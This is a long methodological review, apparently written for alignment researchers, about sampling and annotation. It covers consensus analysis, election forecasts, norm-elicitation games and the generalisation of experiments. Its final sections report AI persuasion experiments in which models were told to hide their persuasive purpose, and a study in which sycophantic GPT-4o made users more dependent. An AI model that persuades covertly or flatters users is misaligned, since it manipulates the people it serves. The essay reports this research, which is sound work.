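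The usual rule is that the first factor should explain at least three times as much variance as the second and that nobody should have a negative loading. Romney and colleagues also doubt that the model applies if the average correlation between people falls much below 0.3. If the labels pass these checks, a dozen or so competent people may be enough to label the remaining items. If they fail, the result may depend on who is in the pool, and tallying votes could hide that. Researchers can run the same calculation on language models' answers about values, with models in place of people.

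Most existing label sets can't be checked this way because, with only about three annotators per item, most pairs of annotators may share hardly any items. Even 50 shared items give only a rough figure for each pair. If two people match on about 75% of them, the corrected figure will typically be off by about 0.12. The check is more reliable than any one pair's figure because it uses every pair at once, but it still needs a pilot study designed for the purpose.

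Rare labels also inflate competence estimates. Suppose two annotators pay no attention to the items and each marks a random 5% of them as harmful. They will match on 90.5%, mostly because both said "harmless", and the formula will give each of them a competence of 0.9. The correction fails because it assumes that people who guess choose each option equally often. Romney and colleagues suggest measuring agreement by covariance instead, which would be about zero in this example. Another solution is to choose pilot items so that roughly half are harmful.

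Screening can also make the check meaningless, because labellers chosen for agreeing with the researchers, as InstructGPT's largely were, will probably agree with each other whether or not the wider public shares their views.

If the labels fail, the researcher can look for groups with different answer keys. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does this with ordinary labels by measuring agreement between each pair of annotators with Cohen's kappa, a score that adjusts for how often each person uses each label. A clustering algorithm then groups annotators who agree, and the researchers collect each group's labels separately.

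### One factor, two answer keys

The three-to-one rule is weaker than it looks. Suppose a pool contains two equal camps, everyone is equally competent, and the camps' answer keys differ on a share d of the yes-or-no items. People in the same camp have a corrected match of D², and people in different camps have (1 − 2d)D². Leaving chance variation aside, it follows that

first factor / second factor = (1 − d)/d.

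If the camps differ on 10% of the items, the ratio is nine to one and the labels pass easily. They keep passing until the camps differ on a quarter of the items. This could happen if conservatives and progressives read most messages the same way but disagree about the political ones. The check would find a shared key, but on the political messages the model would confidently return the answer of whichever camp had more people in the pool.

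The loadings help only when camps disagree about most things. Mueller and Veinott analysed US senators' votes on 19 issues chosen by a trade union federation. The first factor was 25 times the size of the second, which easily passes the ratio test, but more than half the senators had negative loadings. The factor represented the conflict between the parties. Their own method, which didn't use party labels, found four groups, each almost entirely from one party.

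Even a small area of disagreement can matter. In *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) asked 149 people 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after birth. The 135 local women and traditional birth attendants passed the check, with a ratio of 5.5 and no negative loadings. That analysis excluded the other 14, who were doctors, nurses and other trained attendants. When the researchers compared the groups question by question, the trained attendants differed from the traditional ones on 6% of the questions and from the other women on 9%.

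Those percentages are small enough for a combined sample to have also passed, but some of the questions concerned life-threatening bleeding. None of the trained attendants blamed the bleeding on malevolent spirits, compared with 78% of the traditional attendants and 84% of the other women. Nearly all the trained attendants would massage the abdomen of a woman whose womb had failed to contract, but most of the others wouldn't. The real number of differences is probably higher, because the researchers used a very strict test and had only 14 trained attendants. In a related analysis from the same area, *When there is more than one answer key* (Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, 2008) identified two sets of beliefs, one associated with traditional attendants and the other with trained ones.

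The check therefore has to include comparing groups that might differ, item by item. It can only detect differences between groups that are in the sample. If everyone in the pilot is a young graduate, strong agreement among them is no evidence about anyone else. So the pilot needs a more varied pool than the labelling that follows it. Handwerker and Wozniak (1997), in *Sampling strategies for the collection of cultural data*, expect cultural differences to follow differences in life experience, which suggests choosing people by their experience of the subject as well as by age and sex. For insults, that might mean including people who often receive them.

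Majority voting has the same weakness and has no built-in check for it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, lists 21 of them under majority vote as "a site of discrimination". Subjective tasks, such as judging toxicity and safety, were the largest category, at 29% of the papers.

### Does the answer key change with the sample?

The anthropologist Robert Aunger argued that the method fails even in anthropology, the field it came from. *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger 1999) used interviews with 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about which foods they avoided. When Aunger repeated the analysis with changes such as leaving out the youngest people, using fewer questions or coding the answers differently, the resulting shared beliefs were significantly different each time. Random samples from a single ethnic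 group differed from each other almost as much as samples from different ethnic groups did. Aunger could also construct a sample that failed the method's test, although all the other samples passed.

Aunger admits that some of these changes went beyond normal practice. But alignment researchers make similar choices when they decide whom to hire, which items to include and how to handle skipped questions, so the criticism applies to them too. They can respond by repeating the analysis on random halves of the pool and on each major group within it. If an item's answer changes from one half to the other, the responses of a few informants aren't enough to settle it, however high the model's confidence.

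Aunger also argued that people can agree without sharing any tradition. In a study by Boster and Weller, Americans classified foods as "hot" or "cold" as consistently as people whose culture has explicit rules for doing so. The Americans seem to have relied on a food's spiciness and serving temperature. Annotators could all take a similar shortcut, such as marking longer answers as more helpful. They would then pass the check easily, but the researcher would have recovered only a rule about length.

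Researchers have also applied the test inconsistently. Aunger points to studies that claimed a consensus with a ratio of about 2.5, although Romney and colleagues hesitated to call their students' general knowledge a cultural pattern even though the ratio was above five. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes measuring how much better the recovered key and the estimated competences predict people's answers than guessing does. This is easier to interpret than a ratio of factors, but researchers still need to calculate it separately for each group, since a key that predicts answers well on average may predict a minority's answers badly.

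### Mistakes that everyone makes

The model's only wrong answer in the student quiz was about the film *Spartacus*. Most of the students thought the lead actor's surname was Burton, but Kirk Douglas played the part. The model treats agreement as evidence of knowledge, so it can't detect a mistake that most people share. Asking more students from the same campus would probably have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

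This matters less for conventions than for facts. If nearly everyone in London takes "muppet" to be a mild insult, then that is what it means there. But the Bangladeshi women's agreement about malevolent spirits is good evidence only of what people in the area believe. *Latino Cultural Beliefs About AIDS/SIDA* treats the consensus model as a complement to an ordinary knowledge test because the model describes people's own explanations of the disease. An AI developer who wants to know whether medical advice is safe needs doctors or clinical evidence, even if crowdworkers agree closely with each other.

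A majority can be wrong about its own surroundings. Mueller and Veinott reanalysed a study in which 21 managers at one company each reported, for every pair of managers, who went to whom for advice. About two thirds thought that people mainly turned to a few senior managers. The others, who tended to be more central in the company, thought that advice was spread more evenly. The minority's view matched the managers' reports of their own relationships fairly well, so a majority vote would have chosen the less accurate view.

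### Copied answers

The model's estimates are badly wrong when informants copy each other. Suppose that in the example with 200 messages, B copies A, whose competence is 0.8. They now match on every message, and each matches C on 156. The formula gives A and B a competence of 1 and reduces C's from 0.7 to 0.56. A and B then outvote C whenever they disagree with C, even though both sets of answers come from one person.

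Online annotators who never meet could still look up answers on the same website or paste the items into the same chatbot. The factor analysis would show this as very strong agreement, the same result a researcher hopes to see. Suspiciously perfect matches between pairs of annotators are worth investigating, especially on hard items, where honest people would likely make different mistakes.

### Another country or language

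An answer key describes only the population that supplied it, so surveying more Londoners cannot establish what "muppet" means in Ohio. Translation adds another difficulty because it may slightly change a question's meaning.

*Global MMLU* (2024) looked for this problem in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. At least three annotators judged whether each question in the sample depended on cultural or regional knowledge, and whether its answer might change over time. They were unanimous about the effect of time in 12 subjects but disagreed noticeably about the questions on moral scenarios. So even people looking for local assumptions may not agree on where they are.

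A more direct approach is to run the pilot again with informants in the new country and compare the two answer keys. Aunger's results show why that comparison needs a baseline. If the British and American keys differ on 12% of the items, but keys from two random halves of the British pool differ on 10%, chance could explain most of the gap. If the two British halves differ on only 1%, the British labels need changes before they are used for American users.

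## Asking people about others instead of about themselves

Any competent speaker in London can say what "muppet" means, and most have some idea how many Londoners the word offends, though nobody knows exactly. A researcher can use that knowledge by asking "What share of people in Britain would this message offend?" instead of "Does this message offend you?" This makes the reader an informant about an attitude quantity rather than a respondent. The new question has one correct answer, so a young graduate and a retired farmer should in principle give the same one.

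Whether asking people about others corrects for an unrepresentative sample depends on how much people know about each other. The best evidence comes from elections, where their answers can soon be checked against the vote.

### Who will win, and who will you vote for?

The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asks people about a month before a presidential election whom they will vote for. In many years it has also asked which candidate will carry their state. Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared the two questions in 345 state races between 1952 and 2008, with an average of only 38 respondents per race. Forecasts based on who respondents thought would win were correct in 80.9% of races, compared with 69.3% for forecasts based on how they planned to vote. The two forecasts differed in 76 races, and the one based on who respondents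 thought would win was correct in about three quarters of those.

Their explanation is that people already know how some of their friends will vote. Suppose a candidate will get 55% of the vote, and each voter knows the intentions of 11 people, including their own. If those 11 are a random draw, about 63% of voters will find that most of their 11 support the leading candidate. The small lead in votes becomes a larger lead in expectations, which is easier to detect in a small sample. With 38 randomly chosen respondents, a majority would name the right winner about 95% of the time, compared with 73% if they reported only their own votes.

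The model's general formula is

share expecting the Democrat to win = Φ(2√m × (v − 0.5)),

where v is the Democrat's share of the vote, m is the number of people each respondent knows about, and Φ is the area under the normal curve up to that point. Fitting the formula to the survey answers gave an m of about 11. But friends tend to vote alike, so each one adds less information than a stranger would. In a survey from 2000, slightly less than half of the variation in votes was common to people's circles of friends. Allowing for this, Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that people answer as if they had polled about 20 friends.

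The figure of 20 conversations is inferred from how accurate the answers were; nobody observed the conversations, and people could have learned the same things from the news. However, if everyone had relied on the same newspapers and polls, nearly all the respondents in a state would have named the same candidate, and they often disagreed.

Asking people who will win also works badly when the election is far away. In a second collection of polls, mostly American, this question picked the winner in 83% of polls from the last 90 days before the election, compared with 76% for voting intentions. More than 180 days before the election, it was right in only 48%, compared with 63%. Rothschild and Wolfers are unsure why. If the reason is that people don't yet know their friends' intentions, asking about others may also work badly in alignment research, because few people know which chatbot replies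 their friends prefer.

### Forecasts from one party's voters

Rothschild and Wolfers also tried the question on extremely skewed samples. They forecast each state's vote using only the expectations of people who intended to vote Democrat, then did the same with Republicans. The voting intentions of such a sample would give one party 100% in every state, so they compared these forecasts with the intentions of the full sample, which included both parties.

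| Basis of the forecast | People per race | Average error in vote share | Closer to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' expectations | About 19 | 5.0 points | 53% of 306 races |
| Everyone's intentions, same races | About 38 | 5.6 points | 47% |
| Republicans' expectations | About 19 | 4.8 points | 56% of 307 races |
| Everyone's intentions, same races | About 38 | 5.4 points | 44% |

Half the sample, all from one side, therefore gave slightly better forecasts than the whole sample did. Rothschild and Wolfers had first corrected the answers for partisan bias. Across the surveys, 69% of intending Democrats expected the Democrat to carry their state, compared with 27% of intending Republicans, so the correction took about 20 points off the Democrats' figures and added about 11 to the Republicans'. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated both adjustments from the results of the same elections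 they were forecasting. Someone forecasting a future election would have to use adjustments from earlier elections and hope that they still applied, and an alignment researcher usually has no earlier results to use.

The two-group formula from earlier can be used to estimate roughly how much the rewording helps without any correction. Suppose the country is evenly split but 80% of the pool are Democrats. Asking people about their own votes overstates Democratic support by 30 points. When people are asked who they expect to win, the gap between the parties is 42 points instead of 100, so the share expecting a Democratic win is about 13 points too high. Near a tie, each point of vote share in the model corresponds to about 2.7 points of expectations, so the forecast vote would be off by about 5 points. That error is much smaller than 30 points, but it could still lead to the wrong forecast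 in a close race.

### Friends, family and colleagues

Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, asked participants to estimate what percentage of their social contacts would vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate. One poll defined contacts as adult friends, relatives, colleagues and acquaintances the participant had communicated with in the past month.

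The researchers used this social-circle question in two polls before the 2016 US election. In one, with about 44 people per state, answers to it predicted the right winner in 77% of states, compared with 61% for people's own intentions. In the other, the figures were 67% and 65%. In France in 2017, the social-circle question did better on every measure of error in both rounds. In the United States, however, people's own intentions came closer to the actual gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

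*Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), published by CSH, the Viennese research institute where Galesic works, reports eight elections in which the social-circle question gave better predictions. In Austria in 2024, the social-circle question had an average error of 1.9 percentage points per party, compared with 3 for the question about people's own voting intentions.

All eight successes came from representative national samples, and Galesic and colleagues warn that a biased sample will probably give a biased average. Their own data shows why. In August 2016, people who went on to vote for Trump said that about 68% of their contacts agreed with them, and future Clinton voters said about 71%. Suppose the figure is 70% on both sides and the country is evenly divided. A sample in which 80% support Clinton would then put her at

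0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%.

The question reduces a 30-point error to 12 points. A sample of only Clinton supporters would put her at 70%. The eight elections are therefore good evidence that the question gets more information from a small, well-drawn sample, but not that it can make a skewed one reliable.

Correcting for like-minded friends is also difficult because social circles change. Just after the election, the figure had risen to 77% for Trump voters and fallen to 68% for Clinton voters, so a correction based on the August figures would have been out of date.

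### Paying people to match

Election predictions can be checked against a vote count, but judgments about social norms have no such record. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) proposed paying people to predict each other's answers instead. Participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate someone's behaviour is. They earn a bonus if their rating is the one that other participants chose most often. Participants earn nothing for giving their own opinion unless others share it, so their best strategy is to report what everyone is likely to see as the norm.

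Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, used one story about a student who picks up a lost wallet in a coffee shop and walks out with it. Participants chose one of four ratings, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and some could earn £1 for matching the most common rating among other British users of Prolific. Someone who thought Prolific users were unusually relaxed about wallets should therefore have chosen a more lenient rating.

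Researchers can ask people to match the ratings of a group other than their own. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked US-born and foreign-born people about tipping and punctuality, and varied which group's ratings they had to match. A foreign student could honestly give one answer about lateness on an American campus and another about lateness at home. This lets researchers ask about a population without sampling it, as long as the informants know its customs.

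Paying for matches may also discourage self-serving answers. In another of Fallucchi and colleagues' experiments, people did a typing task, learned whether they had done better or worse than someone else, and then rated how appropriate it would be to give the better performer a bonus. Without payment for matching, those who had done worse averaged 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, and those who had done better averaged 0.71. With payment, both groups averaged 0.67. But the gap was clear in only one of the two unpaid rounds, so the benefit may be small.

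Other studies also found that people's stake in the outcome made little difference to the norms they reported. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a follow-up also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, got similar answers from people who divided money, people who received it and bystanders. Castillo, Choo and Grimm (2022), in *Do different people report the same social norms?*, found agreement even between players with conflicting incentives in a more complex game.

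### Students and a broader sample

The clearest comparison of samples is *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025). Krupka and Weber had worked in person with college students. Huffman and colleagues repeated that work online with Americans from Prolific, balanced on age, sex and political affiliation.

Both studies used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide $10 with another. In the standard version, the first person starts with all the money and can give some away. In the "bully" version, each person starts with $5, and the first can also take money. If the first person ends up with $6 and the second with $4, the first has given $4 in the standard version but taken $1 in the bully version. Each version has 11 possible outcomes, which makes 22 ratings to compare.

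Only three of the 22 differed significantly between the students and the broader sample, and chance alone would produce about one. Both groups thought taking was worse than giving. This is good evidence that students can report the norms of a simple money game. But only 152 people in the broader sample did the paid matching task, split between the two versions, so the comparison could have missed small differences.

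The wording of the question had a larger effect. Some participants gave their own judgment of what was socially appropriate instead of trying to match others' answers. For the outcomes that favoured the first person, they rated taking 0.43 points below giving. Participants paid to match others also rated taking lower, but by only 0.22 points, possibly because guessing at other people's guesses made them more cautious.

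Confusion may also have contributed, because about half of the people doing the matching task misunderstood it at first. In *On the Robustness of Social Norm Elicitation*, König-Kersting (2021) found that people gave sensible answers whether or not they understood the task, and that unpaid questions about their own and others' views gave similar results. This is reassuring for norms that nearly everyone agrees on. But on a divisive question, people who ignored the instruction to match would report their own opinions, so the results would again depend on who was sampled.

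*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings from a much larger survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, where students also made up most of the average sample (70%). In the 54 societies with enough students, the students' average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the full samples.

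This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students are in both averages. If students were 70% of every sample, and the averages of students and non-students varied equally between societies but were uncorrelated, the correlation would still be 0.92. Under the same assumptions, 0.98 would imply a correlation of about 0.8 between students and non-students. So the two groups do seem to agree fairly well on which societies are stricter about what. But a correlation would miss a difference that was the same everywhere, such as students being more permissive by the same amount in every country.

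### What the human raters in model tests answered

The difference between the two questions affects a result about AI. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 combinations of a behaviour and a place, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of them from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any of those people did, and three later models each beat at least 96% of them.

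The people gave their own judgments, while the models had to predict the average. A dog lover might rate bringing a dog to class at 8 while knowing that most people would say 3. This would count as a large human error, and a model that answered 3 would do well.

Strimling and colleagues reply that a judgment of appropriateness is mostly a report on a shared norm, so the two tasks are close enough to compare. They also accept that future studies could give people and models the same task. Huffman and colleagues' results partly support this reply, since both questions revealed the same norm, but the difference in size suggests that the questions aren't interchangeable. The models predicted the average ratings well, explaining between 82% and 91% of the variation. The study doesn't show whether they can predict American norms better than Americans can, because nobody asked the Americans to predict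 the average.

The same uncertainty makes it unclear how much the sample matters. If the raters were reporting their own tastes, a different pool could give a different answer key.

Models did much worse when Eriksson and colleagues tested four of them on differences between the 90 societies. As before, the people surveyed gave their own ratings and the models predicted the averages. The differences the models estimated were less than half the measured size. For a typical scenario, their estimates correlated only weakly with the survey results across societies, with average correlations from 0.23 to 0.33. A model can therefore correctly predict that Americans accept laughing at a party more than at a funeral, yet be poor at predicting which societies object to laughing most.

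Skewed samples probably don't explain the weak correlations. Asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings instead of everyone's barely helped. On three questions about values, such as belief in God, the survey's national averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. If its averages for everyday norms are about as good, a perfect model would have scored far above 0.33. The size of the differences between societies is less certain, because recruitment varied across 125 sites and could have made some societies look more different than they are.

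Researchers can also use the matching task to measure which norms people apply to AI. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated splits of money chosen by a person or by a language model acting on someone's behalf. They rated giving away 20% of the money 0.17 points lower when the model had chosen it. Because this was a matching task, the difference reflects what participants expected others to disapprove of, which may not match their own views.

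### When people misjudge each other

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. This could explain part of the 42-point gap between Democrats' and Republicans' expectations, but some of that gap is reasonable. Someone who knows how 11 people will vote, including themselves, has slightly more evidence for their own side. In Rothschild and Wolfers' model, limited information of this kind accounts for about half of the gap. The rest could come from wishful thinking, or from friends resembling each other more than people realise.

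The skew in people's own opinions also affects their reports about others. A researcher can measure this effect by asking annotators both what they think and what they believe others think. If annotators who are offended by a message guess that 70% of the public would be, and the rest guess 30%, then the average guess depends heavily on who is in the pool. If both groups guess about 50%, the makeup of the pool has little effect on the average.

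A mistake that everyone makes won't show up in that comparison. In one of the 2016 polls, participants on average gave Clinton a 53% chance of winning and Trump 43%. Galesic and colleagues suspect that they were repeating media forecasts.

Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake of this kind, in which most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that others support it. Racial segregation in the United States is a classic example. Or suppose 70% of a company's staff don't mind swearing in work messages, but nearly all of them think their colleagues mind it. They keep their messages clean, which reinforces the mistaken belief.

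If a researcher pays these people to match each other's answers, almost all of them will rate swearing as inappropriate. The answers will pass the consensus check, and almost any sample of staff will give the same result. These answers correctly describe the unwritten rule, and an AI assistant that follows it will avoid awkwardness. But they are wrong about what the staff privately think, and a developer who took them as evidence of what the staff want would enforce a rule most of them would happily drop.

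Even a correct report of a norm doesn't show that people endorse it. An American can know that diners are expected to tip, and that other Americans know this too, and still wish restaurants would abolish tipping.

Asking people about both themselves and others can suggest pluralistic ignorance, but a skewed pool can't confirm it. Suppose 70% of a pool of British crowdworkers don't mind swearing, and most of them think the public minds it. Either the public misjudges itself, or these crowdworkers are more relaxed than the public and have judged it correctly. To find out which, a researcher has to ask a representative sample whether they mind swearing.

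## Experiments that measure how AI changes people

An experiment can often use a less representative sample than an opinion survey needs, because it measures how much opinions change rather than what they are. Suppose a researcher tests whether a chatbot can persuade people to support a sugar tax. Some participants, chosen at random, discuss the tax with it, and the rest discuss recycling. If support then averages 58 out of 100 in the first group and 50 in the second, the chatbot moved opinion by about 8 points. If the participants like taxes more than the public does, that bias can raise both averages equally and leave the difference unchanged.

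### Average effects and moderators

Each participant has two possible answers: Yᵢ(1), the support that person *i* would report after discussing the tax, and Yᵢ(0), the support they would report after discussing recycling. The treatment effect on that person is

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

Nobody can observe both answers for the same person. But random assignment makes the treatment and control groups alike on average, so the difference between their average answers estimates the average treatment effect, the mean of τ, among participants. The researcher usually wants the mean of τ in the target population. The earlier two-group formula gives the gap between these two means if we replace each group's average answer with its average effect.

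Chance aside, a convenience sample misstates the average effect only when a moderator, meaning a trait that changes the size of the effect, also affects who takes part. Suppose a chatbot shifts support for a tax by 10 points among people under 45 and by 6 among older people. If half the population is under 45, the true average effect is 8 points, but a sample in which 80% are under 45 gives 9.2. The sample would give the right answer if both age groups shifted by 8 points, even if younger people supported the tax far more to begin with. It would also give the right answer if age didn't affect who took part.

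*Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2018) points out that researchers can correct for such a moderator by reweighting only if they have measured it. For example, people who join Mechanical Turk may be unusually ready to believe what they read on a screen, which would make them easier to persuade. Matching them to the census on age, sex and education would not remove the resulting error.

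### The same experiments on two kinds of people

Political scientists have checked how much unrepresentative samples matter by running the same experiments on crowdworkers and on random samples of the public. Mullinix, Leeper, Druckman and Freese did this with 20 experiments in 2015, and Coppock reports a correlation of 0.75 between the effects in the two kinds of sample. Coppock then repeated 12 other experiments on Mechanical Turk and three of those on new national samples, for 15 replications in total. Most of the treatments were short texts meant to change opinions on subjects such as gun control, free trade and health care.

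Across Coppock's 40 pairs of effects, the original and Mechanical Turk results correlated at 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original experiments, 18 were also significant on Mechanical Turk, all in the original direction. In the three experiments with a new national sample, the Mechanical Turk effects correlated at 0.96 with the new sample's effects, but the new sample's effects correlated at only 0.85 with the original ones. The passage of time may therefore have mattered more than the choice of people, though this comparison rests on ten effects.

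A correlation would stay high even if every effect on Mechanical Turk were twice its true size. In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) therefore compared the sizes of the effects too. They combined the two sets of replications into 27 pairs of experiments and estimated effects separately for 16 subgroups, defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. For each subgroup, they fitted a line relating the effects in the national samples to those on Mechanical Turk. A slope of 1 would mean the effects were the same size in both.

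The slopes ranged from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates, and only the conservatives' slope differed significantly from 1. All but one were below 1, which suggests that effects are slightly larger among Mechanical Turk workers, perhaps because they read more carefully. Of 393 subgroup effects, 59 differed significantly between the samples, about three times as many as expected by chance. No effect was significantly positive in one sample and significantly negative in the other.

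The paper's total of 101,745 survey responses overstates the evidence, because the analyses used 69,599 observations. *Errata*, a list of corrections from 2026, explains that the larger total includes people who were in a survey but not in the experiment, and counts some surveys several times. The estimates did not change.

### Why the results matched

The results may match because the treatments affect nearly everyone by a similar amount, or because the effects vary widely between people in ways that happen to be unrelated to who joins Mechanical Turk. In the second case, the results of the next experiment might not match.

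Coppock and colleagues compared effects across subgroups within each experiment. The subgroups with the largest effects in the national sample were mostly not the ones with the largest effects on Mechanical Turk. If a text really moved women by 10 points and men by 2, women should show the larger effect in both samples. Subgroup effects also clustered around each experiment's overall average. Chance variation around a single shared effect would produce this pattern, so the researchers conclude that effects were similar across people.

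Small subgroups could still hide real differences. Coppock and colleagues expect larger samples to reveal some, but only modest ones. Coppock's earlier paper also used a test that needs no list of moderators. It removes the average effect and checks whether answers in the treated and untreated groups are then spread out in the same way, as they would be if everyone had moved by the same amount. The test found varying effects in 1 of 40 comparisons in the original experiments and 0 of 10 in the new national samples, but in 8 of 40 on Mechanical Turk, where chance would produce about 2.

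The Mechanical Turk samples were mostly larger, so they may have revealed variation that the originals were too small to show. Even then, Coppock estimates that the test had only about a 60% chance of detecting effects that varied across people with a standard deviation of 0.1, when the average effect was about 0.2. With that much variation, one person's response could easily be three times as large as another's. The replications are strong evidence that convenience samples give the right direction and rough size of such effects, but they don't show that everyone responds alike.

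### Where the match fails

Treatment effects on Mechanical Turk and in a YouGov sample matched less closely in a 2014 study by Krupnikov and Levine, with a correlation of 0.41. The study used treatments expected to affect some groups more than others.

Coppock and McClellan (2019), in *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*, repeated five experiments on Lucid, a marketplace that gathers survey-takers from many suppliers. Four led to the same conclusions as before. But in one of those four, which asked people to choose between two responses to a disease outbreak, the size of the effect differed a lot between samples.

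The exception concerned a false rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to make end-of-life decisions without patients' consent. In 2010, corrections from Republican, Democratic and non-partisan sources had all reduced belief in it. People on Lucid in 2016 believed the rumour about as much as the original participants had (−0.17 against −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the corrections reduced their belief much less. Coppock and McClellan doubt that Lucid caused the difference, because the original participants were online volunteers too. They suspect that opinions about the law had hardened in six years, though they can't rule out a difference between the pools. A researcher who had checked only whether the Lucid sample held typical opinions would not have predicted the weaker effect.

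A more general objection is that the national samples also leave out people who refuse surveys. Coppock cites a response rate of 9% for American telephone polls. If only willing people answer in either sample, agreement between the samples is little evidence about everyone else. In *Generalizing Experimental Results*, Hartman and Jessee set out a way to test this using more than 50 experiments run by the survey organisation NORC. When people don't respond to its first invitation, NORC offers a random subset of them more money and visits their homes. Researchers can then compare the treatment effect among these reluctant participants with the effect among those who agreed at once, although people who don't respond to the follow-up are still left out.

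### Persuasion by chatbots

The largest experiments on AI persuasion drew all their participants from Prolific. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved opinion toward that side by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

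The size of the effect therefore depends on people's prior opinions, and crowdworkers' politics often differ from the public's. If half the participants disagreed at first, the other half must have moved by only 3.6 points. A sample with 20 percentage points too few opponents would then understate the average effect by 2.3 points.

The design gives some protection against this because the researchers balanced their 707 issues politically. A left-leaning pool would have too few opponents of left-wing positions and too many opponents of right-wing ones. These errors would partly cancel in the overall average, but not in the result for a single issue.

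Comparisons between persuasion methods are also fairly safe from sampling bias. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. A skewed pool could reverse that result only if the public responded to facts much less than Prolific workers do. That is possible, because participants first had to pass a writing test, which probably excluded some people who struggle with long written arguments.

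The later paper *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. Its two experiments, with 14,779 British adults recruited on Prolific, tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in autumn 2025 and 19.7 points in spring 2026.

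The chatbot conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but most of the signatures they produced came from existing supporters. A sample with too many supporters would therefore understate how much chatbots change minds and overstate how many signatures they collect. Researchers could correct both errors by reweighting the sample by prior support if they knew how many people in the country supported each petition.

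The outcome a study measures may matter more than whom it samples. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (0.05). In the later experiment, telling models to give information about the issue worked well for attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of methods. The methods differed too little in their effect on signing for a correlation to show up easily, so the two effects may still be somewhat related. But a researcher who measured attitudes to predict behaviour could be misled even with a perfect random sample.

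Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Repeating the experiment abroad is a more demanding check than adding more Americans, although the candidates and campaigns changed along with the participants. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in real politics. In the petition experiments, by contrast, the models had instructions to hide their purpose.

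### From short texts to long conversations

Most of the experiments repeated on Mechanical Turk used short texts, and everyone in a treatment group read the same words. In a conversation with an AI, someone who argues back gets different replies from someone who types "ok". Traits such as confidence and curiosity can therefore change both the treatment and a person's response to it, so effects can vary more from person to person.

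Conversations with a model change opinions more than single messages from it. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points and a conversation with it by about 10. For GPT-4.5, the conversation was 52% more persuasive than the message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

One of their results suggests that people don't differ much in what persuades them. The researchers gave some models personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes their age, gender and politics. This made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. If different people needed very different arguments, tailoring would probably have helped more. The large effect of initial disagreement doesn't contradict this, because someone who starts at 90 out of 100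 has only 10 points left to move.

The concern that participants were paid for their attention is harder to dismiss. They could stop after two turns but continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sustain such demanding political conversations outside a survey. A representative sample would not fix this, because the same person might move by 10 points in the experiment but not at all at home, where they would close the window.

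The older replications are therefore a good reason to trust the direction of a chatbot's average effect on the opinions of people who talk to it. They are weaker evidence for the exact size of that effect, and weaker still for effects on particular groups.

### Flattering answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a live experiment in which 800 Prolific workers talked with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI.

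This experiment compared approval with disapproval, so it can't separate the harm done by flattery from the good done by criticism. Separating them would require a neutral version, regardless of who took part.

The researchers also excluded more than half of the people they recruited. Of 1,713 recruits, they screened out 881 and dropped another 32 for failing an attention check. These exclusions affect the comparison only if the people who remained respond to flattery differently from everyone else.

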